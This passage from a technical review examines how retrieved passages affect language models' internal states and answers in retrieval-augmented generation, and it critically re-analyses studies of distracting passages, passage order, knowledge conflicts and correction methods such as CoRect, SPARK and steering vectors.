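A late change is therefore common to conflicts in general, and may only reflect when a model settles on a specific word. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence for this in base versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia. The models first built up support for a general class, such as languages, and then selected a particular member in higher layers.

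Cheng and colleagues placed unrelated facts before questions, which sometimes changed the model's answer. For example, a sentence about the Honda Civic before a question about the original language of a film changed the answer from "French" to "Japanese". Across 106 million combinations, the top answer came from the added context about a quarter of the time in Llama and Mistral and a third of the time in Pythia. They describe two competing pathways, one based on the question and one on the context, whose relative strength determines the answer. Blocking important attention heads in the context pathway could change "Japanese" back to "French". In this account, higher layers turn whichever pathway is stronger into a word.

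Steering experiments also suggest that the last layers aren't the best place to change whether a model relies on the passage or its memory. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested four models on NQ-Swap, adding a vector at one layer at a time to push them towards either source. Control was weaker or less stable in shallow and very late layers than in the layers between. This is only modest evidence about which layers normally determine the source a model uses, though, because a vector added near the end has few layers left to affect.

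### An unselected comparison

Researchers could test whether late layers favor memory by choosing cases where the passage conflicts with the model's memory before seeing how the model responds to the passage. Like Paraselli and colleagues, they would first get the model's answer without a passage, then keep every case regardless of how the model answers with the passage. They should record refusals and unrelated answers separately, since these match neither the passage nor the model's memory.

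At each layer they would compare the two candidate answers:

m_l = logit_l(passage's answer) − logit_l(remembered answer)

If late layers favor memory, the average m across all cases should decrease from the middle of the model to the end. Both Ma and colleagues and Zhang and Lin tracked only the correct answer, so their results can't show whether that answer lost support or its rival gained it.

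The experiment would also need prompts without a passage, because the remembered answer may gain support in late layers anyway. Only a change in m beyond the change without a passage would indicate how the model handles the conflict. Half of the passages should correct a mistaken memory and half should contradict an accurate one, to separate the effect of an answer's source from the effect of its truth. The two answers should begin with different tokens, and the prompt should make the reply begin with the answer so that opening phrases don't affect the result.

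Even then, researchers couldn't tell from a fall in m what caused it. They could replace the late feed-forward outputs with those from a run in which the passage and memory agree, and check whether the model's choice changes. They should do this both when the model follows the passage and when it doesn't, and weight the results by how often each outcome occurs.

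## Several passages at once

A search usually returns several passages, so a relevant one tends to reach the model along with others that don't help. Yeh and Li tested this with prompts containing one relevant passage and three others, which were either all distracting or all random. They shuffled the passages so that the relevant one wasn't always in the same place, and compared the results with prompts that contained only a relevant passage.

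In their plots, the final states for the mixed prompts lie close to those for a relevant passage alone. Yeh and Li conclude that a single relevant passage anchors the model's internal state, and that models can attend to useful evidence and suppress the rest. If that's right, a search system can return many passages with little risk, and Yeh and Li say broader retrieval can help.

### Testing the anchoring claim

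Yeh and Li also trained a linear probe to distinguish the final hidden states for a relevant passage alone from those for a relevant passage with three distracting ones. If the states are similar, the probe should do little better than guessing. The table gives the probe's accuracy, with the states' average distance from its decision boundary in parentheses.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA | StrategyQA |
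|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.66 (0.22) | 0.62 (0.21) | 0.65 (0.20) | 0.98 (0.26) |
| Llama4-17B | 0.70 (0.20) | 0.70 (0.24) | 0.74 (0.21) | 0.93 (0.18) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.60 (0.26) | 0.46 (0.21) | 0.67 (0.27) | 0.51 (0.21) |

Two of these accuracies are high, although Yeh and Li describe them all as low. For Gemma and Llama on StrategyQA, the probe almost always correctly detected whether the prompt included the distracting passages. The distances from the relevant-only state are small there too, so the extra passages seem to shift the state slightly but consistently.

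Even the low accuracies are weak evidence of similarity, because the probe uses only 16 dimensions and could miss a difference in the others. Yeh and Li did not train a probe on prompts where the accompanying passages were random, so the plots are the only evidence for the claim about those prompts.

The comparison also lacks a control. Yeh and Li compare the mixed prompts with prompts that contain a single unhelpful passage. To show that the relevant passage keeps the hidden state from shifting, they would need prompts with four distracting or four random passages and no relevant one. A shared first word could also explain some of the similarity, since a model that finds the answer in a mixed prompt will often start its reply with the same word as it would given the relevant passage alone.

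Accuracy results support part of the claim more directly. Gemma answered about 8% of easy TriviaQA questions correctly when the prompt held one distracting passage, but 82.6% when it held three distracting passages and a relevant one. The model clearly used the relevant passage, but it is less clear from these figures how much the other passages still reduced accuracy.

### Accuracy with three extra passages

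The cost is largest on hard questions. The table shows the percentage of these that each model answered correctly.

| Model and dataset | Hard questions | Relevant only | With three distracting | With three random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 50 | 65.2 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Gemma, NQ | 83 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 48.6 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 134 | 70.5 | 58.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemma, StrategyQA | 45 | 44.3 | 27.9 | 30.8 |
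| Llama, TriviaQA | 42 | 62.8 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama, NQ | 82 | 64.0 | 47.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama, PopQA | 107 | 79.8 | 67.9 | 83.7 |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 60 | 35.3 | 27.1 | 34.3 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 41 | 64.5 | 55.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen, NQ | 79 | 66.7 | 51.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 48 | 81.0 | 57.1 | 93.8 |
| Qwen, StrategyQA | 60 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 39.1 |

Three distracting passages lowered accuracy in every row, by about 14 points on average. They also lowered it in all 12 comparisons on easy questions, by 5 to 6 points on average. Yeh and Li say that accuracy is "largely preserved" when a relevant passage is present, which is fair for easy questions but not for hard ones.

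Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even when the hidden states are similar. On NQ, the probe couldn't separate Qwen's mixed prompts from its relevant-only prompts, yet Qwen's accuracy on hard questions fell by 15.5 points. On StrategyQA, the probe separated Llama's prompts 93% of the time, but Llama's accuracy on hard questions fell by only 8.2 points. Part of the mismatch may arise because Yeh and Li don't split the probe results by difficulty. Qwen lost less than a point on easy NQ questions, so the changes on hard ones may have been too few to affect the probe much. But on hard questions, even a small turn of the state can change an answer, as the section on relevant passages explained.

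Random accompanying passages did less harm than distracting ones in 22 of the 24 comparisons. With random passages added, Llama's accuracy fell by less than a point on average across its question groups, and Qwen's rose by about the same amount. Gemma's fell by about 7 points on average and by 14.4 on easy StrategyQA questions. Gemma refused to answer most often when its only passage was random, so more refusals may explain this drop. Yeh and Li report only the correct answers for mixed prompts, so it is unclear how many of the other responses were refusals.

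### Small groups of questions

In the table, three random passages appear to raise Qwen's accuracy on hard PopQA questions by 12.8 points, to 93.8%, but there are only 48 of these questions. If each counted once and the two groups were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.7 points, so the rise is just under two standard errors. Chance alone would produce about one difference of that size among 24 comparisons. The fall to 57.1% with distracting passages is about 2.6 standard errors, which is better evidence but still imprecise.

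The sample sizes behind these percentages are also unclear, because Yeh and Li seem to have collected several replies per question. The questions may also differ between conditions, because a question can enter the distracting mixture only if the search found enough distracting passages for it, while the random mixture requires just one relevant passage. If questions with many distracting passages are harder, some of the apparent harm from distraction comes from the questions themselves.

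The pattern across cells is therefore stronger evidence than any single cell. It is clearest for hard NQ questions, where all three models lose 14 to 16 points, each on 79 to 83 questions.

### Twenty passages without filtering

To test their advice, Yeh and Li gave the models all 20 retrieved passages, including the unhelpful ones. They describe the results as comparable to those with a relevant passage alone. The table shows the change in percentage points.

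| Dataset and difficulty | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, easy | −0.1 | +4.9 | −1.4 |
| TriviaQA, hard | −3.7 | −19.0 | +3.5 |
| NQ, easy | +9.4 | +5.5 | +6.6 |
| NQ, hard | −8.6 | −6.9 | −14.3 |
| PopQA, easy | −5.9 | −4.8 | −3.8 |
| PopQA, hard | −1.4 | −14.4 | −22.5 |
| StrategyQA, easy | −1.2 | −3.7 | −5.4 |
| StrategyQA, hard | −20.1 | −4.9 | +3.9 |

On easy questions the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. All three models improved on NQ, where Gemma went from 79.8% to 89.2%, perhaps because a list of 20 passages often contains several relevant ones and one of them states the answer more plainly. On hard questions accuracy fell in 10 of the 12 cases, and the average change over all 12 was a drop of 9 points. Llama fell from 62.8% to 43.8% on TriviaQA. Systems need retrieval most on hard questions, so calling the results "comparable" understates the loss.

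Yeh and Li don't say whether every question in this test had a relevant passage among its 20. Their percentages give a hint, because 22 of the 24 scores would be impossible with one reply to each question in a group. For example, Llama's score on its 42 hard TriviaQA questions is 43.8%, but 18 correct replies would make 42.9% and 19 would make 45.2%. So the test either left out some questions or used several replies to each.

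If Yeh and Li left out the questions for which the search found nothing relevant, the test measures only how well models cope when the search succeeds. If they kept those questions, failed searches caused some of the losses, and the models handle noise better than the table suggests.

A rough formula shows what is at stake. Let r be the share of questions for which the list contains a relevant passage, and A the model's accuracy when it does. Tuned models rarely answer hard questions correctly without a relevant passage, so

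accuracy on hard questions ≈ r · A

A longer list raises r and usually lowers A. Assuming every question in the 20-passage test had a relevant passage, Llama's A on TriviaQA fell from 62.8% to 43.8%, so r would have to rise by 43% to compensate, for instance from 50% of questions to about 72%. Gemma's A fell only from 65.2% to 61.5%, so a 6% rise in r would be enough.

Even this calculation is biased against long lists, because it compares them with supplying only a relevant passage. No real system can do that, since it doesn't know in advance which passage is relevant. A fairer test would compare 20 search results with the top five or ten.

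Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, argue against using more than about ten passages. They searched Wikipedia for questions from NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. As the number of retrieved passages grew, the share of questions with at least one relevant passage soon levelled off, especially with a reranker, while the share of passages that were relevant kept falling. With embedding-based search, over 60% of questions had at least one passage in the top ten with a distracting effect above 0.8 (see the section on distracting passages).

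But the most distracting passages were usually near the top of the list, and those further down scored close to zero, so going from 10 passages to 20 might add little harm as well as little benefit. Cuconasu and colleagues based their advice on what the search returned and didn't measure answers with 20 passages. Retrieving broadly makes sense when the first few results often miss the answer, but Yeh and Li's results don't support it as a general rule.

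### The claim that random passages help

The idea that random passages can improve answers comes from *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu et al., 2024). For each of 10,000 NQ questions, the researchers gave the models a Wikipedia passage known to contain the answer and up to 18 random passages. The models were Llama2-7B, MPT-7B, Phi-2 and Falcon-7B, all compressed to 4-bit precision. The researchers instructed them to answer in at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if no passage contained an answer, and cut off every reply after 15 tokens.

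Llama2 scored 56.4% with the answer passage alone. When the answer passage came right before the question, adding 14 random passages before it raised the score to 58.6%, but adding only one lowered it to 48.6%. When the answer passage was farthest from the question, 14 random passages lowered the score to 35.3%. Llama2 improved only when the answer passage came right before the question and followed a dozen or more random passages. With eight random passages before the answer passage, MPT improved from 21.5% to 29.1%, but Falcon fell from 43.3% to 37.0%.

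The widely quoted gain of 35% comes from a separate experiment with real search results. *Rethinking Relevance* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), a short version of the study, reports that Llama2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four retrieved passages and 25.3% with 15 random passages added. That is a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or 35% of a low starting score. The search had found a passage containing the answer for about 48% of the questions, so Llama2 failed to give many answers that were in its prompt.

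Reddit posts raised the score to 27.9%, more than Wikipedia passages did, and strings of random words raised it to 26.3%. The improvement therefore can't have come from the content of the added text. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that the models' attention had been too concentrated, since its entropy (a measure of how widely it is spread) tripled when they added random passages. They don't claim to have shown that this was the cause.

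*The Powerless Noise* reproduced the original gains from random passages and ruled out 4-bit compression as the cause. It attributes the gains to the prompt and the length limit, which spoiled many replies when there were few passages. The problem was clearest in Llama3-8B, whose accuracy rose from 14.6% with the answer passage alone to 68.7% with 12 random passages added. Without the random passages, 73.6% of its replies contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a repeat of the instruction to extract at most five tokens, and nearly all of those replies were wrong.

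The researchers then put the prompt into each model's chat format, allowed replies of 100 tokens, and removed both the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with no random passages and with 14.

| Model | Original prompt, none | Original prompt, 14 | Revised prompt, none | Revised prompt, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
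| Llama3-8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3-7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, random passages slightly lowered every model's score. When the prompt was reworded to invite the model to say it was unsure, random passages again raised Qwen2.5's score by about two points, but not the other models' scores. Because the effect depends so much on phrasing, it is a poor reason to add random passages to a working system.

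However, *The Powerless Noise* re-tested this on newer models only with a known answer passage next to the question. The 35% came from an experiment with real search results. That experiment used the same restrictive prompt and length limit, so the same explanation probably applies, but the paper doesn't test it there.

### Whole documents and newer models

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and also found no benefit from random text. The test used 270 questions about long reports, papers and other documents. Each model received the document that contained the answer, either alone or with two or four others. The extra documents were either what Yeh and Li would call distracting (on the same topic but without the answer) or random (taken from other questions' distractors).

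| Model | Source alone | Two distracting | Two random | Four distracting | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

For gpt-5-mini, distracting documents did more harm than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the two document counts (p = 0.016). The other two models showed no consistent difference. All the losses are much smaller than those in Yeh and Li's hard groups, but the comparison is loose because Luo and colleagues didn't separate easy questions from hard ones, and the answers to their questions depend on particular documents rather than general knowledge.

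They chose the two kinds of extra document to be similar in length, so that only the topic would differ. But with two extra documents, the median prompt was about 11% longer for distracting documents than for random ones. Some of gpt-5-mini's 3-point gap could come from the added length, and each score comes from a single run.

### The order of the passages

The order of the passages mattered a lot for older models. In Cuconasu and colleagues' 2024 experiments, Llama2 with 18 distracting passages in the prompt scored 37.8% when the answer passage was next to the question, 23.5% when it was at the far end and 18.0% when it was in the middle. Researchers call the weaker performance in the middle the lost-in-the-middle effect.

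The 2025 study of positional bias found a much weaker version of the same pattern in newer models. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7% as Cuconasu and colleagues moved one relevant passage through five positions among weak distractors. Across their controlled tests, position changed accuracy by up to about 5 points. A strong distractor also had a larger distracting effect at the beginning or end of the list (36–44%) than in the middle (28–34%).

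This symmetry limits what a system can gain by rearranging its results. A search ranks both relevant and highly distracting passages near the top, so moving the top results into the positions the model uses best promotes both kinds. Given the top five results of a reranked search, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.7% with the highest-ranked passages in those positions and 71.0% with the passages in random order. None of the arrangements differed significantly from random shuffling in any of the four models tested.

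Luo and colleagues fixed the source document's position in each prompt across models, so *MUDDLE* provides little evidence about order. Yeh and Li shuffled their four passages, which averages over positions but sometimes put the relevant passage in a poor position. Judging by the 2025 results, poor placement would account for at most a few points of the 14 to 16 lost on hard NQ questions. But hard questions may be more sensitive to position than average, and Cuconasu and colleagues didn't report them separately.

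## Detecting and correcting the shift

A search system can't tell in advance which passages will help, but the model's hidden states change as it processes them. Several methods use these changes while the model is answering. Some detect text that conflicts with the model's memory, while others alter hidden states or word probabilities so that the model relies more on one source. Most aim to make models follow the passages more closely, which improves accuracy only if the passages are right.

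### Detecting conflicts with a probe

ProbeRAG, the system from Gao and colleagues, checks retrieved text one statement at a time. GPT-4o splits the passages into short factual statements, and an embedding model keeps only those closest in meaning to the question. This should remove most random text, but it will miss many distracting statements because they are also close to the question.

The language model then processes each remaining statement separately, and a probe classifies the hidden state as agreeing or conflicting with the model's memory. The probe, trained on MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs facts with edited versions, may raise many false alarms if conflicts are rare, even with its 80–89% accuracy on other datasets. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements conflict with memory and the probe classifies 85% of each kind correctly. It would flag 85 real conflicts and 135 statements that don't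 conflict, so only 39% of its flags would be correct.

The probe also can't tell which side of a conflict is wrong. ProbeRAG always favors the passage. It puts markers around the conflicting statements, and the researchers fine-tune the model to minimize

L = (1 − λ) · L_text + λ · average of (1 − a_ij)

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the training text, a_ij is the attention that position i gives to a marked token j, and λ sets the balance. Giving more attention to marked statements lowers the second term, whether the statements are true or false.

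ProbeRAG's largest gains came on ConFiQA, a benchmark that puts false statements in its passages and counts the passage's answer as correct. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 49.0% to 91.7% on the single-step questions, and from 22.5% to 87.7% on questions with several false statements. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, it rose only from 46.0% to 53.3%. Qwen3-8B reached 55.7% on SQuAD with ProbeRAG, while a decoding method that needs no training reached 67.4%. ProbeRAG also takes a lot of computation, because it needs GPT-4o or another model to split the passages and an extra run of the language model for each statement.

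LUMINA (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) is meant to flag hallucinations by comparing how much a model uses the context with how much it uses its internal knowledge. This comparison can show that a reply departs from the passage, but not that the reply is false. For example, a model that receives the list of film castings and still answers "Jimi Hendrix" is relying on memory, and its answer is correct.

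### Combining an intermediate layer with the last

Layer Fused Decoding (LFD) is meant to recover information from the retrieved passage that late layers may have weakened. Sun and colleagues based it on the measurements described in the section on layers. For each new word, LFD picks one layer from the second half of the model and combines that layer's word probabilities with the final ones.

To choose the layer, LFD applies the logit lens just before and just after each feed-forward network. The internal knowledge score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of word probabilities:

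IKS_l = JSD(p_l before, p_l after)

LFD picks the layer with the lowest score, on the assumption that its feed-forward network adds the least memorized knowledge. But a low score shows only that the network barely changes the predicted words, not how much information from the passage the layer's state contains.

If i is the chosen layer and L the last one, LFD scores each candidate token t by

f(t) = log p_i(t) + log p_L(t)

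and applies a softmax. This is the same as multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling. A filter first removes tokens that are too improbable compared with the final layer's leading candidates.

In Sun and colleagues' example, the passage supports "Real Madrid" but the model answers "Barcelona". Suppose the final layer gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.5 and "Real" 0.3, while the chosen layer gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying the two layers' probabilities gives 0.10 for "Barcelona" and 0.18 for "Real", so the answer changes to "Real Madrid". If the passage had wrongly supported "Barcelona", the same calculation could have changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

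The table shows LFD's gains over ordinary decoding, which always takes the most probable token, in percentage points.

| Model | NQ | RGB | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.6 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Every result improved, but most gains were small, and the choice of layer made much difference only for DeepSeek. In the other three models, picking a layer at random lowered results by at most 2.3 points compared with picking the layer with the lowest score. When Sun and colleagues used the same layer throughout, the best layer for each dataset beat LFD by 1.8% on NQ and 0.2% on HotpotQA.

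Changing the prompt may also help more than LFD does. LFD's published NQ prompt resembles the restrictive one in *The Powerless Noise*, where revising the prompt and relaxing the length limit raised Llama2's accuracy by about 20 points. The two studies' setups differ, but LFD's 2-point gain is small enough that it might disappear with a better prompt.

LFD needs little extra computation because it reuses a layer the model has already computed. It increased the time per token by 24%, from 42 to 52 milliseconds, and the additional GPU memory used in decoding by 41%. However, the prompts in these tests always included the documents needed to answer the question, so the results don't show how LFD performs after a failed search.

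### Removing what opposes the passage's answer

CoRect, the method from Ma and colleagues, changes hidden states instead of final probabilities. It first has to guess which word the passage supports. For each candidate v, it compares two runs and averages the difference over the last k layers:

S(v) = average of [log P_l(v | full prompt) − log P_l(v | instruction only)]

CoRect takes the highest-scoring words and adds a bonus to each word's score for the attention the final layer gives to copies of that word in the context. It then selects the word with the highest total as its target.

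The comparison run leaves out both the passage and the question, so the score can also favor words that come from the question. In the earlier example about a television series, the full prompt would raise both the correct "111" and the "5" from the question compared with the instruction alone. Keeping the question in the comparison run would better isolate the passage's contribution.

Once CoRect has a target with unembedding vector w, it adds a correction to the feed-forward output u_l of every suppressive layer (one where u_l · w < 0):

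φ_l = −α · (u_l · w / ‖w‖²) · w

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of u_l that points against w.

Suppose w = (3, 4) and u_l = (2, −4). Their dot product is 6 − 16 = −10, so the feed-forward network's output lowers the target's score. Since ‖w‖² = 25, the correction with α = 1 is 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), and the new output is (3.2, −2.4). Its dot product with w is 9.6 − 9.6 = 0, so it no longer lowers the target's score. With α = 2, the output would be (4.4, −0.8) and its dot product with w would be +10, so it would raise the target's score. On NQ, accuracy was highest at α = 1 and lower at α = 2.

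In the same example, if the remembered answer has the unembedding vector (4, −3), at right angles to w, CoRect does not change the output's support for it. That support is 8 + 12 = 20 before the correction and 12.8 + 7.2 = 20 after it. So if late layers cause errors mainly by promoting the remembered answer, CoRect raises the competing answer without removing that promotion. Ma and colleagues prove that the target's logit increases, but only by assuming that later layers pass the correction on unchanged.

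The table compares CoRect with context-aware decoding, a simpler method that runs the model with and without the passage but adjusts only the final word probabilities. The scores are exact match, the percentage of replies that match an accepted answer.

| Model | NQ-Swap, ordinary | NQ-Swap, context-aware | NQ-Swap, CoRect | NQ, ordinary | NQ, context-aware | NQ, CoRect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
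| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 60.7 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5 | 65.7 | 70.4 | 46.3 | 33.5 | 56.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 49.3 | 74.6 | 76.5 | 44.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

On NQ-Swap, the simpler method achieves most of CoRect's gain, so changing the hidden states adds little there. CoRect's advantage is clearer on NQ, where context-aware decoding lowered accuracy in three of the four models.

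Correcting the state also works better than forcing the model to write the target word. In one example, forcing the target produced "Ciff Richard", while CoRect produced "Cliff Richard". CoRect has to run the model at least once more for the comparison and also correct the layers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this slows the model noticeably, although CoRect can reuse some of the computation between runs.

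### Learning when to use memory

Instead of always favoring the passage, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, trained a model to vary how much its feed-forward networks contribute. At each layer and position, a small gate computes a number between 0 and 2 and multiplies the feed-forward output by it:

g_l = 2 · σ(w_l · h_l + b_l)

new state = h_l + g_l · u_l

Here w_l and b_l are the gate's learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gates start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. A value of 0.5 halves the network's contribution, and 1.5 increases it by half. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gates add only about 131,000 parameters in total.

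Li and colleagues trained the gates by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the required format. They asked each model a question five times without a passage and treated an answer as remembered if it appeared at least three times. They then supplied a passage supporting the correct answer if the remembered one was wrong, or a passage similar to the question but without the answer if it was right. The training set for Qwen3-8B had about equal numbers of both kinds of passage.

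They then measured the two cases separately, along with cases where memory and passage were both right. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average F1 scores over six datasets. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Memory | Passage | Ordinary RAG | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| right | wrong | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| wrong | right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

SPARK made the model better at keeping correct answers without making it worse at learning from correct passages. This is more useful than a gain on a test that only rewards following the passage. But wrong passages still hurt the model's performance a lot, since it scored just 52.0 on questions it had usually answered correctly without a passage.

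In the main test, where passages were generally helpful, SPARK raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 only from 75.1 to 75.9. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved more, from 56.0 to 67.0, but part of that gain came from learning the answer format. Averaged over three of the datasets, rewarding only the format produced more than half of SPARK's gain over ordinary RAG, but almost none of the gain on one of them, SearchQA.

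The gates respond to the type of conflict, though not very precisely. A classifier given only the gate values from Qwen3-8B distinguished the two types with a score of 0.707, where 0.5 is chance. The gates moved furthest from 1 in layers with many neurons that responded differently to the two types, and most of these neurons were in late layers.

Li and colleagues also ran CoRect on the same datasets. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 56.0 to 60.8 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 75.1 to 61.0. Ma and colleagues reported gains in every model they tested, but they didn't test any Qwen3 models. CoRect may depend heavily on its settings, which Ma and colleagues adjusted to the type of task, or Li and colleagues may not have reproduced it well. Baselines can also differ between studies. With ordinary RAG, Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% on ConFiQA's single-step questions in Gao and colleagues' study and 27.2%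 in Li and colleagues' study.

### Steering with the average shift

The most direct correction is to calculate the average shift and add or subtract it. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* uses questions that a model answers correctly alone but incorrectly after a passage with a false answer. At the last prompt token, the researchers average the hidden states for each condition and subtract:

v = average h (question alone) − average h (with false passage)

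The vector v is the average shift with its sign reversed, and it is used to change the state h in one layer to h + αv. A positive α moves the state back towards the question-only state and should make the model favor its memory, while a negative α increases the shift and should make it favor the passage. The chosen layer is the one where the average states with and without the passage have the lowest cosine similarity, excluding the final layer because its state may mostly reflect the next word.

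The table shows how often each model gave the remembered answer or the passage's answer on NQ-Swap, before and after steering towards it.

| Model | Remembered answer (%) | Passage's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

The direction also worked on other datasets without retraining, but the gains varied widely. A direction and strength chosen on NQ-Swap raised Llama's rate of remembered answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact.

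Some of the apparent transfer may come from a drop in the number of valid replies. In a separate check of steering strength on MacNoise, another conflict dataset, Llama's rate of remembered answers rose from 46.7% to 72.4%, while valid replies fell from 1,047 to 749. If the rates are shares of valid replies, the number of remembered answers rose only from about 489 to 542. On CounterFact, the same calculation gives a decrease, from about 780 to 753.

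Much of the conflict direction may also reflect having text before the question, whatever that text says. Directions computed in the same way from passages that agreed with the model's memory and from irrelevant passages had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.88 with the conflict direction. On ParaConflict, steering with the conflict direction raised the rate of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, and steering with the irrelevant-passage direction raised it to 74.0%. Yeh and Li's comparison with prompts that have no passage has the same problem.

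Adding one vector takes almost no computing time, but it lowers accuracy when the passage doesn't conflict with the model's memory. On questions that Llama had answered perfectly, steering towards memory reduced accuracy by 2 to 19 points across four datasets, and steering towards the passage reduced it by 8 to 15. A system would therefore need to detect conflicts before steering, and someone would still have to choose whether to steer towards memory or the passage.

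### When the passage is wrong

A simple calculation shows when favoring the passage improves accuracy. Suppose that in every conflict either the passage or memory is right, and the passage is right in a share p of cases. If a method changes the answer from memory's to the passage's in a share s of conflicts, regardless of which is right, then

change in accuracy = s · p − s · (1 − p) = s(2p − 1)

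With s = 0.2, accuracy rises by 12 points if passages are right in 80% of conflicts and falls by 12 points if they are right in 20%. How often they are right depends on how well the model can answer without them. On an easy question, a passage that contradicts the model's answer is usually wrong, unless the question has more than one valid answer. On a hard question, the passage may be the only source of the right answer.

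Common benchmarks miss this harm because they count a false answer as correct if the passage states it. CoRect's 27-point gain for Llama2-13B on NQ-Swap means the model gave the substituted answer more often. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* reports that steering raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% on 100 questions from RGB with deliberately false passages. The replies counted as improved include one that changed the winner of the 2018 World Cup final from France to Germany and one that changed the release of GPT-3 from June 2020 to June 2010.

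A model can be right to follow a passage over its memory, such as when a company's rules have changed since the model learned them. But such scores measure whether the model follows the passage, not whether its answer is correct. The RGB examples also list positive values of α, which should favor memory according to the paper's equation, so it isn't clear which way the researchers steered the model.

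CRAG is closer to ordinary retrieval because its web results can be outdated, noisy or only partly relevant. Steering raised the four models' scores on CRAG by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, or about 6 to 12 of the 500 questions. Li and colleagues list noisier real-world retrieval as future work for SPARK.

Only SPARK and the steering study tested both following the passage and keeping a remembered answer. Ma and colleagues did not test cases where the model should keep its remembered answer, and Sun and colleagues always supplied the documents that contained the answer. In the steering study, the researchers choose which source to favor, so the method does not determine which one is trustworthy.

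SPARK comes closest to making that judgment, but it may have learned a simpler rule. In its training data, the helpful passages support an answer, while the wrong ones only resemble the question and lack the answer in the model's memory. The gates could therefore learn to use memory when a passage contains no clear answer, without learning to recognize a false answer. Consistent with this explanation, SPARK raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B followed deliberately false passages in ConFiQA from 21.3% to 30.3% on questions with several reasoning steps, and by smaller amounts on the benchmark's other two parts.

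A fairer test would use ordinary search results and report separately how many wrong answers a method corrects and how many right answers it spoils. It should also include random passages, where the main problem in tuned models is refusal. Researchers could subtract the average shift that random passages cause in a middle layer of Gemma, then check whether the model answers the easy TriviaQA questions it now refuses. They would also need to test hard questions, where restoring the question-only state could bring back the wrong answers that refusing prevents.
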